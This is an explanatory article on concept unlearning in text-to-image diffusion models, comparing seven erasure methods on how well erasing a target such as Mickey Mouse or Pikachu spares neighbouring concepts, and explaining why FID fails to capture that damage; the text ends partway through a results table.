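# Pinpoint-ness in concept unlearning: measuring whether erasing one concept spares the others

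## How concepts are erased from image generators, and what it means to hit only one

Concept erasure, or concept unlearning, changes a trained image generator so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as a cartoon character, a painter's style or a celebrity's face. Pinpoint-ness is how well the change spares similar concepts. For example, a generator that has had Mickey Mouse erased should still produce Minnie Mouse on request. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term as one of six criteria for comparing seven erasure methods.

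The target concept is the one to be erased. A neighbouring concept, such as Minnie, resembles the target or relates to it and should survive. An unrelated concept has no evident tie to the target. The original model is the generator before any editing, and it is the baseline for every measurement.

People want to erase concepts from text-to-image models because these models learn from huge collections of captioned pictures scraped from the web, which contain copyrighted characters, private faces and explicit material. Cleaning the data and retraining takes a lot of computation and may not work. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimate that retraining Stable Diffusion, the openly released model used in most of this research, would take more than 150,000 hours on A100 chips. They also point out that Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers did filter the data, still produces explicit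 images and draws ordinary subjects less well than earlier versions. Filters on the finished image take few resources, but anyone who has the source code can remove them. These problems have led to interest in editing the trained model itself.

### From a prompt to a picture

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove noise. In training, engineers add a known amount of random noise to a picture and adjust the network until it predicts that noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, subtracts part of that estimate, and repeats until a clean image is left.

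*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes the parts of Stable Diffusion. An autoencoder compresses pictures into much smaller arrays of numbers, called latents, and expands latents back into pictures. The denoising network, a U-Net, works on latents instead of pixels, which saves a great deal of computation. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors that guide what the U-Net draws.

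That encoder usually comes from CLIP, a model that places texts and images in one vector space, so that a program can compute how similar a caption and a picture are. It splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a vector for each. The encoder mixes information between tokens, so a word's vector also carries information about other parts of the prompt. In a prompt for a puppy, Lu and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector of the marker that closes the prompt, and the image generator still produced a puppy. An edit that blocks only the word itself therefore leaves traces of the concept in the vectors of other tokens.

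The token vectors influence the image through the U-Net's cross-attention layers. Each layer has two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, which convert a token's vector $e_i$ into a key $W_k e_i$ and a value $W_v e_i$. Each region of the half-finished image supplies a query. The more closely a region's query matches a token's key, the larger the share of that token's value the region takes in. An attention map plots these shares for one word, such as "banana", and shows where the banana is forming in the image. Every word of every prompt passes through the same matrices, and no row of $W_k$ belongs to Mickey Mouse, so he can't be erased by deleting a row.

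One more mechanism matters here, because several erasure methods turn it to their own purpose. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the program exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing) + \alpha\,[\,\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing)\,]$$

Here $z_t$ is the latent at step $t$, $c$ the encoded prompt, $\varnothing$ the empty prompt and $\alpha$ a number greater than 1. The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes, and multiplying it by $\alpha$ pushes the picture harder towards what the user asked for. This technique is called classifier-free guidance.

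### Where the methods intervene

Kim and Qi sort erasure methods into three families. Fine-tuning continues training the network with a new goal that includes forgetting the target. Closed-form editing writes the goal as a least-squares problem in a layer's weights and solves it without a training loop. Intervention at generation time leaves the weights unchanged and alters the sampling instead.

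On Moon and colleagues' hardware, the closed-form method UCE took less than a minute per concept, while the slowest fine-tuning method, SA, took more than 476 hours. Intervention at generation time needs no preparation, but *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) notes that a user can bypass it by switching the module off, as with a filter.

These are the seven methods in the benchmark.

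| Method | Family | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| SLD (Safe Latent Diffusion) | generation time | Takes the target as a negative prompt and steers each denoising step away from it |
| AC (Ablating Concepts) | fine-tuning | Trains the model to treat the target as a substitute, for instance "grumpy cat" as "cat" |
| ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) | fine-tuning | Trains the model to predict noise that leads away from the target |
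| SA (Selective Amnesia) | fine-tuning | Trains the target towards a substitute, holds important weights in place and rehearses other concepts |
| Receler | fine-tuning | Trains small add-on modules that remove the target from the output of each cross-attention layer |
| UCE (Unified Concept Editing) | closed-form | Solves for new cross-attention matrices that map the target's words to a substitute |
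| MACE (Mass Concept Erasure) | closed-form and fine-tuning | Clears traces of the target from the surrounding words, then trains one small add-on per target to suppress attention to it |

These categories are a convenience, and some methods fit more than one. Kim and Qi classify MACE as closed-form editing, while Lu and colleagues call it a fine-tuning framework; it does both, one after the other. Receler trains its add-ons but, like the generation-time methods, leaves the original weights unchanged.

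ESD shows how guidance can serve erasure. Write $\epsilon_0$ for the prediction of the original model. ESD trains the edited model until its prediction for the target $c$ approaches

$$\epsilon_0(z_t, \varnothing) - \eta\,[\,\epsilon_0(z_t, c) - \epsilon_0(z_t, \varnothing)\,]$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. This is the guidance formula with the sign of the bracket reversed. The same difference that used to push the picture towards Mickey Mouse now pushes it away, and it does so from inside the weights, so that there is no module for a user to disable.

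### The objective has two parts

Behind most of these methods lies one idea about what a successful edit would be. Zhao, Zhang and Yin (2026), in *CoreUnlearn*, write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\,\|f_t(e_u, z; \theta) - f_t(e_p, z; \theta_0)\|_2 \;+\; \sum_{e_n} \|f_t(e_n, z; \theta) - f_t(e_n, z; \theta_0)\|_2\Big]$$

In this formula, $f_t(e, z; \theta)$ is the network's output at step $t$ for a prompt with encoding $e$ and noise $z$. The weights $\theta_0$ belong to the original model and $\theta$ to the edited one. The first term moves the output for the undesired concept $e_u$ to the original model's output for a substitute $e_p$, which most papers call an anchor. The second term keeps the output for each retained concept $e_n$ where it was.

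Zhao and colleagues list several kinds of substitute in use, including empty prompts, broad categories and weighted mixtures of several text embeddings. When Moon and colleagues ran AC and SA, they used "animated character" as the substitute for cartoon characters and "middle aged man" or "middle aged woman" for celebrities. An edited model that succeeds on the first term will therefore generate some middle-aged man when prompted for Tom Cruise.

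The second term is meant to make the erasure precise, but it is a sum over only the concepts that somebody has chosen to list. Zhao and colleagues say that researchers should choose the retained concepts with care, yet in their experiments comparing methods, the only entry they use for this purpose is the empty prompt. With that list, the term doesn't specifically protect Minnie Mouse, so the model can still draw her only if the change to the weights happens not to affect her.

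Some methods omit the second term. In the formulas Moon and colleagues give for the seven methods, SA and UCE each have an explicit term that preserves other concepts, while the losses for AC and ESD contain only the term that changes the target concept. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) similarly criticizes fine-tuning methods in general because they usually encourage preservation with an extra penalty rather than enforcing it through the structure of the edit.

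The formula also treats all retained concepts alike. Minnie Mouse and a tractor would each contribute one term to the sum, even though erasing Mickey poses quite different risks to them.

### Pinpoint-ness, locality, specificity

Moon and colleagues define pinpoint-ness as how accurately a method removes the target concept while keeping unintended effects small. The effect they have in mind is over-erasing, in which the model also forgets similar concepts. Their score takes words close to the target in CLIP's vector space and counts how often the edited model can still draw them. A high score means that these neighbouring concepts survived, but the score doesn't measure whether the target was removed, even though removal is part of the definition.

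Erasing Mickey Mouse can also erase Minnie Mouse. In the examples Moon and colleagues published, the original model produced a recognisable Minnie in nine images out of ten. After Mickey was erased with ESD, UCE, Receler or MACE, it produced none in ten, while after erasure with AC it still produced nine. Ten images are a small sample, but a fall from nine to zero is unlikely to be due to chance.

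"Locality" is an older term for an idea similar to pinpoint-ness. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) uses it to mean the ability to keep generating content unrelated to the target. The paper pairs locality with robustness, which means that the target stays erased when the user paraphrases, and notes that researchers in natural language processing had already discussed both properties. Its locality test erases one class of CIFAR-10, a standard set of ten object categories, and checks the other nine. If the target is the cat, those nine include both the dog, which is closely related, and the ship, which is not. The average weights all nine equally, so it can hide heavy damage to dogs when ships and aeroplanes are unharmed.

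Lu and colleagues prefer the term "specificity", which they define as keeping the edited model's output distribution close to the original's for prompts semantically unrelated to the erased concept. Taken literally, this leaves out Minnie when Mickey is erased, because the two are related. Their examples fit the problem better than their definition does. They worry that erasing the actor Paul Walker may also erase Paul Wesley, because the two names share a word and because a portrait of either man begins as the same vague face in the first denoising steps. They also want to erase Bill Clinton without harming everyone else called Bill or Clinton. People who share a first name are unrelated in meaning but close together in the model, so a search for related meanings would not find them.

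Locality, specificity and pinpoint-ness differ first in which concepts they protect. Locality covers every concept other than the target, whether close to it or far from it. Specificity by definition covers only the far ones, though MACE's tests also include other members of the target's category, such as other artists when the target is an artist. Pinpoint-ness concentrates on the close ones, where the benchmark is designed to find unintended damage.

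Specificity is also a stricter standard than the pinpoint-ness score. As Lu and colleagues word it, specificity requires the same distribution of images as before the erasure. The pinpoint-ness score requires only that the thing named in the prompt be recognisable. In one example, Moon and colleagues erased Pikachu, the yellow creature from the Pokémon games, and prompted the edited models for a photo of a banana. The models edited with ESD, SA and Receler failed to draw one, and the model edited with MACE drew a banana in the wrong colour. If bananas count as unrelated to Pikachu, the miscoloured banana violates specificity. Its effect on the pinpoint-ness score depends on whether the detector, the program that decides which concepts an image contains, still classifies it as a banana.

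*TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) separates these demands. One of its requirements, "local preservation", is that the model respond almost as it did before to prompts close in meaning to the forgotten concept, because damage is most likely there. Another, "distributional fidelity", is that the full spread of images for each harmless prompt stay close to the original, not just an average over many prompts. Local preservation is the closest concept to pinpoint-ness in the recent literature. It is stricter than pinpoint-ness, since a model could still draw Minnie every time but only in a single pose.

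### The border around a concept

Erasing only one concept requires knowing where that concept ends. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., 2025) defines this boundary using sets. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of all concepts. The editor picks an erase set $\mathcal{E}$, and the preserve set is everything else, $\mathcal{P} = \mathcal{C} \setminus \mathcal{E}$. The erasure is incomplete if the edited model still draws a member of $\mathcal{E}$, and it has done damage if the model can no longer draw a member of $\mathcal{P}$.

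The same picture can therefore count for or against a method, depending on what the erased concept is meant to include. Huang and colleagues point out that a model may still draw jeeps after "car" has been erased, and they treat this as a failure because a jeep is a car. Someone who wanted to remove saloon cars but keep off-road vehicles would consider the same model precise.

For everyday objects, Saha and colleagues define the erase set as the target concept and everything below it in a tree. They group 79 kinds of object under 11 broader classes and attach sizes, colours and materials to each, so that "vehicle" sits above "car" and "car" above "red car". Erasing "car" should also remove red cars and small wooden cars but spare buses and trucks. Erasing "red car" should spare the red bus. The rule is explicit, easy to apply and consistent with ordinary usage. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion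 Models with Concept Hierarchy* also uses a tree, and adds that when an editor erases several related concepts together, the broader concept above them should survive. That is sensible for a handful of dog breeds, but it is harder to say what should survive when the list includes most of the dog breeds the model can generate.

There is no such tree for characters, faces and styles, which are the targets people actually want to erase. Moon and colleagues leave ordinary objects out of their benchmark because they consider it unrealistic to ask a generator to forget cars. They acknowledge that there is no standard definition of a concept, and choose their targets by category: ten characters, ten artists, ten celebrities and three kinds of unsafe content. Choosing proper names makes the problem of definition look smaller, because a name seems to refer to one thing.

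The benchmark draws a target's neighbours from WordNet, a lexical database, by taking the hundred entries with the highest CLIP similarity to the target. Moon and colleagues use "mickey" as a neighbour of Pikachu, which makes sense because a model that has forgotten Pikachu should still draw Mickey. But when the target is Mickey Mouse, "mickey" is a short name for the concept being erased, and is likely to have a very high similarity score. Unless someone removes it by hand, a method would lose points for successfully erasing the target.

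Moon and colleagues test whether erasing Pikachu spares bananas, lemons and yellow birds, which treats the colour yellow as lying outside the concept. Few people would dispute this, since Pikachu's rights holder has no claim on other yellow things. But people also recognise Pikachu partly by his colour, just as they recognise Mickey partly by his ears and gloves. In a sample output from the paper, the vision-language model used as a detector identifies Mickey by his black ears, red shorts and white gloves, and Minnie shares two of these features. It seems, then, that a concept can't be separated from its neighbours by assigning each feature to one side or the other, because the neighbours share the individual features and only the combination is unique to the target.

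Most methods use a keyword to specify the concept to erase. The editor types "Mickey Mouse", and the method works on the encoding of those two words. In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that a keyword is both too narrow and too broad. It is too narrow because a concept can be worded in many ways. "The first Black U.S. president" produces Barack Obama without naming him, and "a yellow fruit that monkeys love" produces a banana. The researchers also added noise to the encoding of a prompt and found that the model still drew the concept with high probability, so the concept occupies a region of the vector space, and the keyword marks only one point in it. The keyword is too broad because its region overlaps with those of other concepts. The encoding of "man" shares features such as faces and bodies with that of "woman", so a method that suppresses one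 will weaken the other.

Their remedy is to describe the target with a set of prompts that place it in context. They map "Barack Obama waving" to "a man waving", and so on through many situations, rather than mapping "Barack Obama" to "a man". They report that adding this step to existing methods improves both erasure and retention, and they attribute the better retention to the weaker correlation between a prompt in context and the neighbouring concepts. The step is useful and describes the target more faithfully than a single name does, but it doesn't help with the jeep, because the person who writes the prompts still decides what counts as the target.

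The choice of substitute also affects how much an erasure harms other concepts. In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) erased ten targets with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the kind of substitute. Substitutes that overlapped with the target left more of it intact and did less harm to the concepts around it. Distant, unrelated substitutes suppressed the target more strongly and did the most damage, both to close neighbours and to concepts in general. In their terms, the choice of substitute implicitly sets a "semantic erasure boundary". An editor who picks "animated character" for convenience is therefore also influencing how much Minnie is damaged, probably without noticing.

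### An ideal result, stated as a distribution

Many papers try to avoid the argument about words by using a model trained without the target as their reference. George and colleagues call a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data the gold standard, and treat erasure as an approximation that takes less computation. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) put "gold standard" in quotation marks in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a paper about generative AI in general, and with good reason. Developers can remove individual pictures from a training set, but "Spiderman" as a general notion is a pattern that the model learns across many pictures, and Bogen, Cooper and colleagues see no obvious way to turn the wish to remove it into a concrete task for an algorithm. Even a model trained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman might produce something that resembles him,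 since such models generalise beyond their training data. The question of where the concept ends also comes up earlier, when whoever prepares the training set must decide whether to keep a photograph of a child in a Spiderman costume.

George and colleagues go further than naming a reference, however, and define the result they want. Let $p_{\text{pre}}(x \mid y)$ be the probability that the original model produces image $x$ for prompt $y$. Let $E(x)$ be a "forget energy", a number that is large when the image clearly shows the target and zero or nearly so when it does not. The ideal edited model $p^*$ is the one that departs least from the original while its images contain, on average, no more than a small amount $\delta$ of the target:

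$$p^* = \arg\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid y)\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}(\cdot \mid y)\big)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{y,\,x \sim p(\cdot \mid y)}[E(x)] \le \delta$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Under standard conditions the problem has exactly one solution:

$$p^*(x \mid y) = \frac{p_{\text{pre}}(x \mid y)\, e^{-\beta E(x)}}{Z(y)}$$

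The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(y)$ rescales the probabilities for each prompt so that they add up to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prompt "a famous cartoon mouse" gives Mickey in 60 images out of 100, Minnie in 30 and Jerry, of *Tom and Jerry*, in 10. If Minnie and Jerry have zero energy and the penalty on Mickey is large enough to remove him entirely, the formula gives Minnie in 75 images and Jerry in 25. Minnie is still three times as likely as Jerry, because the remaining images share the freed probability in proportion to their original probabilities, and no substitute for Mickey is needed.

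This is the clearest statement of the ideal in the recent literature. It improves on a keyword by defining the concept through images, so a picture of Mickey counts as one whatever prompt led to it. Under this formula, an edited model asked for Mickey should draw what the original drew on the rare occasions when it was asked for Mickey and drew something else, though users might not want those pictures.

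$E$ determines where the concept's border lies, and George and colleagues compute it with CLIP. For Pikachu, they take four short descriptions, one of which is "Pikachu, the yellow Pokemon character", and average the image's similarity to each. Below a threshold $\tau$ the penalty is exactly zero, and above it the penalty rises exponentially. They call the threshold the key design choice, because without it even harmless images with a faint likeness to the target would be penalized. Whether a yellow bird or a plush toy with pointed ears counts as Pikachu therefore depends on whether its average CLIP similarity exceeds $\tau$. If $\tau$ is too low, the bird is penalized for its colour, and if it is too high, a slightly unusual Pikachu escapes the penalty.

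## Why precision is scored separately from completeness

A useless model can get a perfect mark if only the target or only its neighbouring concepts are tested. If someone claims to have erased Mickey Mouse but has left the original model untouched, the model can still produce Mickey, but it would get a perfect mark on a test of Minnie Mouse and other neighbouring concepts. If someone damages the weights so badly that the model produces only coloured noise, it would get a perfect mark on a test of Mickey alone, even though every other concept is gone too.

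The two-part training objective has the same loopholes. The retention term is zero if the edited weights $\theta$ equal the original weights $\theta_0$. The erasure term is zero if the model responds to every prompt with the substitute, so that even a request for a tractor produces an animated character. A successful edit has to make both terms small, so an evaluation has to measure both erasure and retention.

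Real edits can come close to either extreme. After Moon and colleagues used UCE to erase unsafe content, it still appeared in 60.3% of images, against 64.7% for the original model. Pinpoint-ness fell only from 0.609 to 0.571, and UCE ranked best of the seven methods in that category on precision alone. SA is near the other extreme. Averaged over all categories, the models it edited produced a neighbouring concept on request only 13% of the time, against 59% for the original.

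Researchers routinely measured completeness before they paid much attention to precision. Moon and colleagues compared the evaluations in six papers that introduced erasure methods and in four earlier benchmarks. All ten measured whether the target disappeared, but Moon and colleagues credited only MACE with testing pinpoint-ness. This count is a little strict, since Receler's locality test also covers some close neighbours. Even so, most evaluations of the time didn't test whether a close neighbour such as Minnie survived.

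### Results for seven methods

The table gives the benchmark's overall results. Target proportion is the share of images made from prompts for the target that still show it. Both scores are averages over characters, artists' styles, celebrities and unsafe content.

| Model | Target proportion (lower is better) | Pinpoint-ness (higher is better) | Rank for erasing the target | Rank for sparing neighbours |
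|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.649 | 0.592 | – | – |
| UCE | 0.250 | 0.535 | 6 | 1 |
| AC | 0.301 | 0.528 | 7 | 2 |
| SLD | 0.228 | 0.502 | 5 | 3 |
| Receler | 0.086 | 0.316 | 1 | 4 |
| MACE | 0.148 | 0.306 | 3 | 5 |
| ESD | 0.143 | 0.260 | 2 | 6 |
| SA | 0.173 | 0.131 | 4 | 7 |

The original model is the baseline for both columns. It draws a requested neighbour only 59% of the time, so UCE, with a pinpoint-ness of 0.535, preserved about nine tenths of the original model's ability to draw neighbours.

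Methods that erase more of the target tend to spare fewer neighbouring concepts. UCE, AC and SLD keep most neighbouring concepts but leave the target in 23% to 30% of images. The other four methods remove much more of the target, but their pinpoint-ness falls to about half the original's or lower. The rank correlation between erasing and sparing, calculated from the table, is about −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. With only seven methods, a correlation of that size would arise by chance more than one time in ten, so on its own it is weak evidence of a general conflict.

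These methods date from 2022 to 2024, and Moon and colleagues ran them on Stable Diffusion v1.5, so the scores don't measure how well the newest methods perform. Later work has found a similar pattern, though. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, tested thirteen methods, including newer ones, and found none that combined strong erasure with strong preservation of neighbours. *ActErase* (2026) describes the same split between two other methods for erasing everyday objects. STEREO removes the target well but badly damages other objects, while AdaVD spares the other objects but leaves too much of the target. The paper presents its own method as a better balance.

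In these results, however, one score isn't enough to predict the other, because more complete erasure doesn't always come with more damage to neighbouring concepts. Receler beats ESD, MACE and SA on both completeness and pinpoint-ness, though its lead over MACE in pinpoint-ness is slim. UCE likewise beats AC on both. On these averages, someone who cared only about these two properties would have no reason to choose ESD, MACE, SA or AC.

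The averages also combine different cases. Each category counts for a quarter of the total, so three kinds of unsafe content weigh as much as ten cartoon characters. UCE's average target proportion of 0.250 comes mostly from unsafe content, at 0.603, and artists' styles, at 0.363. For characters, the target proportion is 0.034 and pinpoint-ness is 0.503, compared with 0.578 for the original model. For someone who wants to erase only characters, the conflict between erasing the target and sparing other concepts is therefore milder than in the table's averages.

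### Why general quality scores can't replace pinpoint-ness

Most papers do check what else the model can still draw, but often with a general score. A common choice is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a statistical distance between two sets of images. A program passes both sets through an image-recognition network called Inception, which converts each picture into a vector of features. The program then computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the vectors in each set, and from these the distance:

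$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_a - \mu_b\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_a + \Sigma_b - 2(\Sigma_a \Sigma_b)^{1/2}\big)$$

Moon and colleagues generated images from 30,000 captions in COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes, and compared them with real COCO photographs. A lower value means the two sets of images are more alike.

MACE can sharply reduce pinpoint-ness without worsening FID. When it erased copyrighted characters, pinpoint-ness fell by about a third, from 0.578 to 0.383, while FID improved slightly, from the original model's 13.203 to 12.988. Erasing artists' styles lowered pinpoint-ness from 0.698 to 0.469, while FID improved to 13.094. Erasing celebrities halved pinpoint-ness, from 0.482 to 0.241, while FID improved to 12.975.

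Precision is scored separately mainly because everyday captions rarely name the target's neighbours. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out that most concepts in COCO are only weakly related to the erased one, so scores based on COCO captions reflect overall usability and miss damage to close concepts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of the 30,000 captions mention a neighbour of Mickey Mouse and the edited model gets all 60 pictures wrong. The other 99.8% of the images are unaffected, so the mean and covariance across the full set will hardly change.

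The slight improvement in FID also doesn't mean that MACE made the model better. FID compares images with real photographs, so the score can improve if everyday scenes look a little more photographic, whatever happens to cartoon characters. Moon and colleagues also calculated FID-SD, which compares the edited model's images with the original model's. MACE scored 4.561 and ESD 4.481, so both changed the output for everyday captions by about the same amount. But FID-SD uses the same captions, so it doesn't measure the effect on the neighbours either. SLD scored 4.484, almost the same as ESD, although its overall pinpoint-ness is nearly twice as high.

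*Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) says earlier papers left FID out of their object and style experiments because FID on a general dataset typically varies little with the concept erased. In its own tests with 10,000 COCO captions, the unedited model had an FID of 21.32. After erasure with the paper's method, FID was 21.70 for nudity, 22.17 for churches and 22.39 for Van Gogh's style.

Replacing the formula and the Inception network may not solve this problem. In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) reject FID partly because Inception was trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and so is unreliable on images outside that range. They compared eleven erasure methods using a distance computed from CLIP's vectors instead. But they still took the captions from COCO, and when the targets were objects, almost every method appeared to have very little effect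 on other concepts.

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* keeps FID but computes it separately for images of each retained concept. When AdaVD erased Snoopy, the FID was 8.56 for SpongeBob, 5.79 for Pikachu and 5.72 for Mickey, but only 2.32 for dogs. All four values were lower with the paper's own method. FID can therefore detect damage to neighbouring concepts when the prompts name them. It isn't a reliable measure of closeness to the target, though, since "legislator", with no evident tie to Snoopy, scored 6.07 with AdaVD. Together, these two experiments suggest that the choice of captions matters more than the choice of formula.

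The result for unsafe content also supports this. After MACE erased it, FID on the COCO captions rose sharply, to 22.153, and pinpoint-ness fell from 0.609 to 0.133. Many COCO captions describe people, a concept closely related to nudity and violence, so here the captions probably do include many of the concepts that the edit damaged.

FID can also rank a precise method below an imprecise one. For copyrighted characters, SLD has a worse FID than ESD (15.932 against 13.959) but much higher pinpoint-ness (0.525 against 0.329). A developer who chose between them by FID would pick ESD, which loses more of the neighbouring concepts.

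ImageReward, a score for how well a picture matches its prompt, is a better substitute. Moon and colleagues computed it on the same COCO captions, and it ranks the seven methods in almost the same order as pinpoint-ness, with a rank correlation of about 0.89. It may therefore be a useful warning sign. But it doesn't measure damage to neighbouring concepts, and for UCE it rose from 0.172 to 0.193 while pinpoint-ness fell from 0.592 to 0.535.

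*Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence from harmless concepts that tend to appear alongside the target, such as stars in pictures in the style of Van Gogh. The study prompted each edited model for the harmless concept and used CLIP to check whether the image matched that word better than 80 unrelated ones. When MACE erased Van Gogh's style, FID improved from 14.12 to 12.60, but the success rate for stars fell from 89% to 5%. The study tested only one such word for each target, so it can't show how far the damage spread, but it does show that FID can improve while a model almost completely loses an ordinary concept.

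This limits what a combined score can achieve. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) combines FID with the success rate of attempts to bring the target back, using an average that is high only when both results are good. If FID doesn't register the loss of Minnie, the average won't either. *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025), a survey that also covers text, recommends reporting broad preservation and preservation close to the target separately, because severe damage near the target "can be averaged away", while a test of close neighbours alone could miss a general collapse.

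### When completeness matters more

For harmful content, there is a good case for putting completeness first. A single image that escapes the edit may do serious harm, whereas losing a neighbouring concept is often only an inconvenience. Some over-erasure is acceptable in a picture generator for young children, for example. If removing nudity also removes swimwear and Renaissance paintings of Venus, the children lose very little, because the product has almost no legitimate use for those concepts.

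But concepts closely related to harmful content are often ones that most users need. Even the developers of a children's app would want it to draw people. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested whether models could still do this after nudity was erased, and found that some methods, including Receler, failed in up to 38.58% of cases. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the original model passed the check for "person" 97% of the time, compared with 11% after STEREO erased nudity. Human annotators found figures in many of STEREO's pictures, but these were degraded and barely recognisable.

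Some applications depend most on the concepts closest to the erased one. A publisher of medical textbooks may want to block pornography but needs accurate pictures of bodies, and a history teacher may want to block gore but needs pictures of battlefields. A model that over-erases may be safe but unfit for these uses. *Generative Model Unlearning* similarly argues that, for systems in general, developers shouldn't judge a safety edit by a harmfulness score alone, because the edit can also block legitimate medical, legal, educational or scientific material.

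Extra damage to neighbouring concepts often brings no extra safety, although the case for completeness assumes it does. SLD, ESD and MACE left unsafe content in almost the same share of images (33.9%, 34.3% and 34.4%), but their pinpoint-ness scores were 0.541, 0.124 and 0.133. AdvUnlearn, a method that trains against hostile prompts, left nudity in 23.6% of images in Kim and colleagues' tests with ordinary prompts, and its success rate for "person" fell to 36%. ESD left nudity in only 3.2% and kept "person" at 89%. So even developers who put completeness first need a separate precision score to find out whether they are damaging neighbouring concepts without making the model safer.

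Over-erasure is harder to justify for copyrighted characters and artists' styles, because it harms users and artists who had no part in the request. *Generative Model Unlearning* warns against turning a request of limited legal scope into broad suppression of creative work.

For celebrities, the methods barely differ in completeness. All seven reduced the target proportion from 0.628 to below 0.1, and UCE, MACE and SA brought it to 0.002 or less. Pinpoint-ness was 0.371 for UCE, 0.241 for MACE and 0.099 for SA, compared with 0.482 for the original model. Someone comparing only the erasure scores would have no reason to prefer UCE to SA, even though a model edited with SA fails to draw nine out of ten of the neighbours requested.

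## How to run the pinpoint-ness test and read its score

To compute a pinpoint-ness score, the tester finds a hundred words close to the target, generates ten pictures for each word with the edited model, and reports the share of pictures in which a detector finds the thing named. The score is easy to misread because it depends heavily on which words the tester picks, and because two tables by Moon and colleagues contradict each other on celebrities and artists' styles.

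### The procedure, step by step

The tester begins by choosing the words. Moon and colleagues score the entries in WordNet against the target with CLIP and keep the hundred highest. A CLIP score is normally the cosine similarity of two vectors:

$$s(w, c) = \frac{v_w \cdot v_c}{\|v_w\|\,\|v_c\|}$$

Here $v_w$ is CLIP's vector for the word and $v_c$ is its vector for the target. The value is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The paper doesn't specify whether $v_c$ comes from the target's name or from pictures of the target. The choice could change the list, because a name may score higher for words that appear beside it in captions, while a picture may score higher for words for things that look similar.

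Each target has its own list of a hundred words and therefore its own baseline, so the tester has to run both the original and the edited model on every list.

The next step is to generate ten images for each neighbouring word from the prompt "a photo of {word}". To test whether the target is gone, Moon and colleagues instead used a language model to write about 10,000 varied prompts per target, because real users write more detailed prompts than "a photo of" sentences. Since the neighbouring words are tested only with the plain prompt, a high score means that the edited model can still draw a banana on its own, but it might fail to draw a monkey peeling a banana on a beach.

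The fixed prompt works poorly for artists' styles. Two of Van Gogh's neighbours in the benchmark are "manet" and "renoir", and "a photo of manet" reads as a request for a picture of Manet himself. Someone who has erased Van Gogh's style will mostly want to know whether the model can still imitate Manet's. The model may produce a painting even though the prompt says "photo".

The next step is detection. The benchmark has ready-made classifiers for celebrities' faces and for unsafe content. For concepts without a classifier, which must include nearly all the neighbouring words, Moon and colleagues use InternVL2.5-8B, a vision-language model that takes images and text as input and outputs text. In their published instructions, InternVL2.5-8B receives three reference images generated by the original model and one image generated by the edited model for the same prompt.

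The vision-language model first checks whether any of the references clearly shows the concept, and returns "wrong" if none does. Otherwise it lists the features that identify the concept in the references, compares the fourth image with them feature by feature, and returns "yes", "no" or "idk". It returns "yes" only if most features match beyond doubt, and "idk" if the resemblance is partial.

Moon and colleagues wrote these instructions for detecting the target, and their paper gives no separate set for neighbouring words. It also doesn't describe removing unsuitable words from the hundred. Presumably they used the same instructions, with "banana" in place of "Pikachu", and kept every word. Anyone who wants scores comparable with the published ones should take both details from the released code.

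If the same instructions do apply, the test is stricter than it first appears, because the edited model's banana has to resemble the original model's bananas. A good image of a banana in an unusual setting or a different artistic style may be rated only "idk". The miscoloured banana that MACE produced after erasing Pikachu may fail for the same reason.

Assuming that only "yes" counts as a hit, this strictness affects both of the benchmark's main scores. It makes the erasure look more complete, because a doubtful Mickey doesn't count as Mickey, but less precise, because a doubtful banana doesn't count as a banana either.

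The last step is to average. If $h_w$ is the number of hits among the ten images for word $w$, the score is

$$P = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{w}\frac{h_w}{10}$$

The score gives all hundred words equal weight, however closely they relate to the target, so it can hide a serious loss. When UCE erased Mickey Mouse, Minnie's complete disappearance lowered the score by only 0.009. UCE scored 0.608 for Mickey, which is 84% of the original model's 0.727, and a reader couldn't tell from that figure that Minnie was gone.

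### Pikachu on eight words and on a hundred

The choice of words affects the results for Pikachu even more. Moon and colleagues published the result for each of eight hand-picked words, along with the average over all hundred words. Four of the eight name animated characters or similar figures (Easter bunny, Mickey, minion and Stitch), and the other four relate to Pikachu's colour or shape (banana, bunny, lemon and yellow bird).

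The table compares the two lists. Each percentage is a retention ratio, the edited model's score divided by the original model's score on the same list.

| Model | Share of images still showing Pikachu | Score on 8 words | Retention on 8 words | Score on 100 words | Retention on 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.856 | 0.85 | – | 0.765 | – |
| UCE | 0.008 | 0.69 | 81% | 0.750 | 98% |
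| AC | 0.477 | 0.76 | 90% | 0.732 | 96% |
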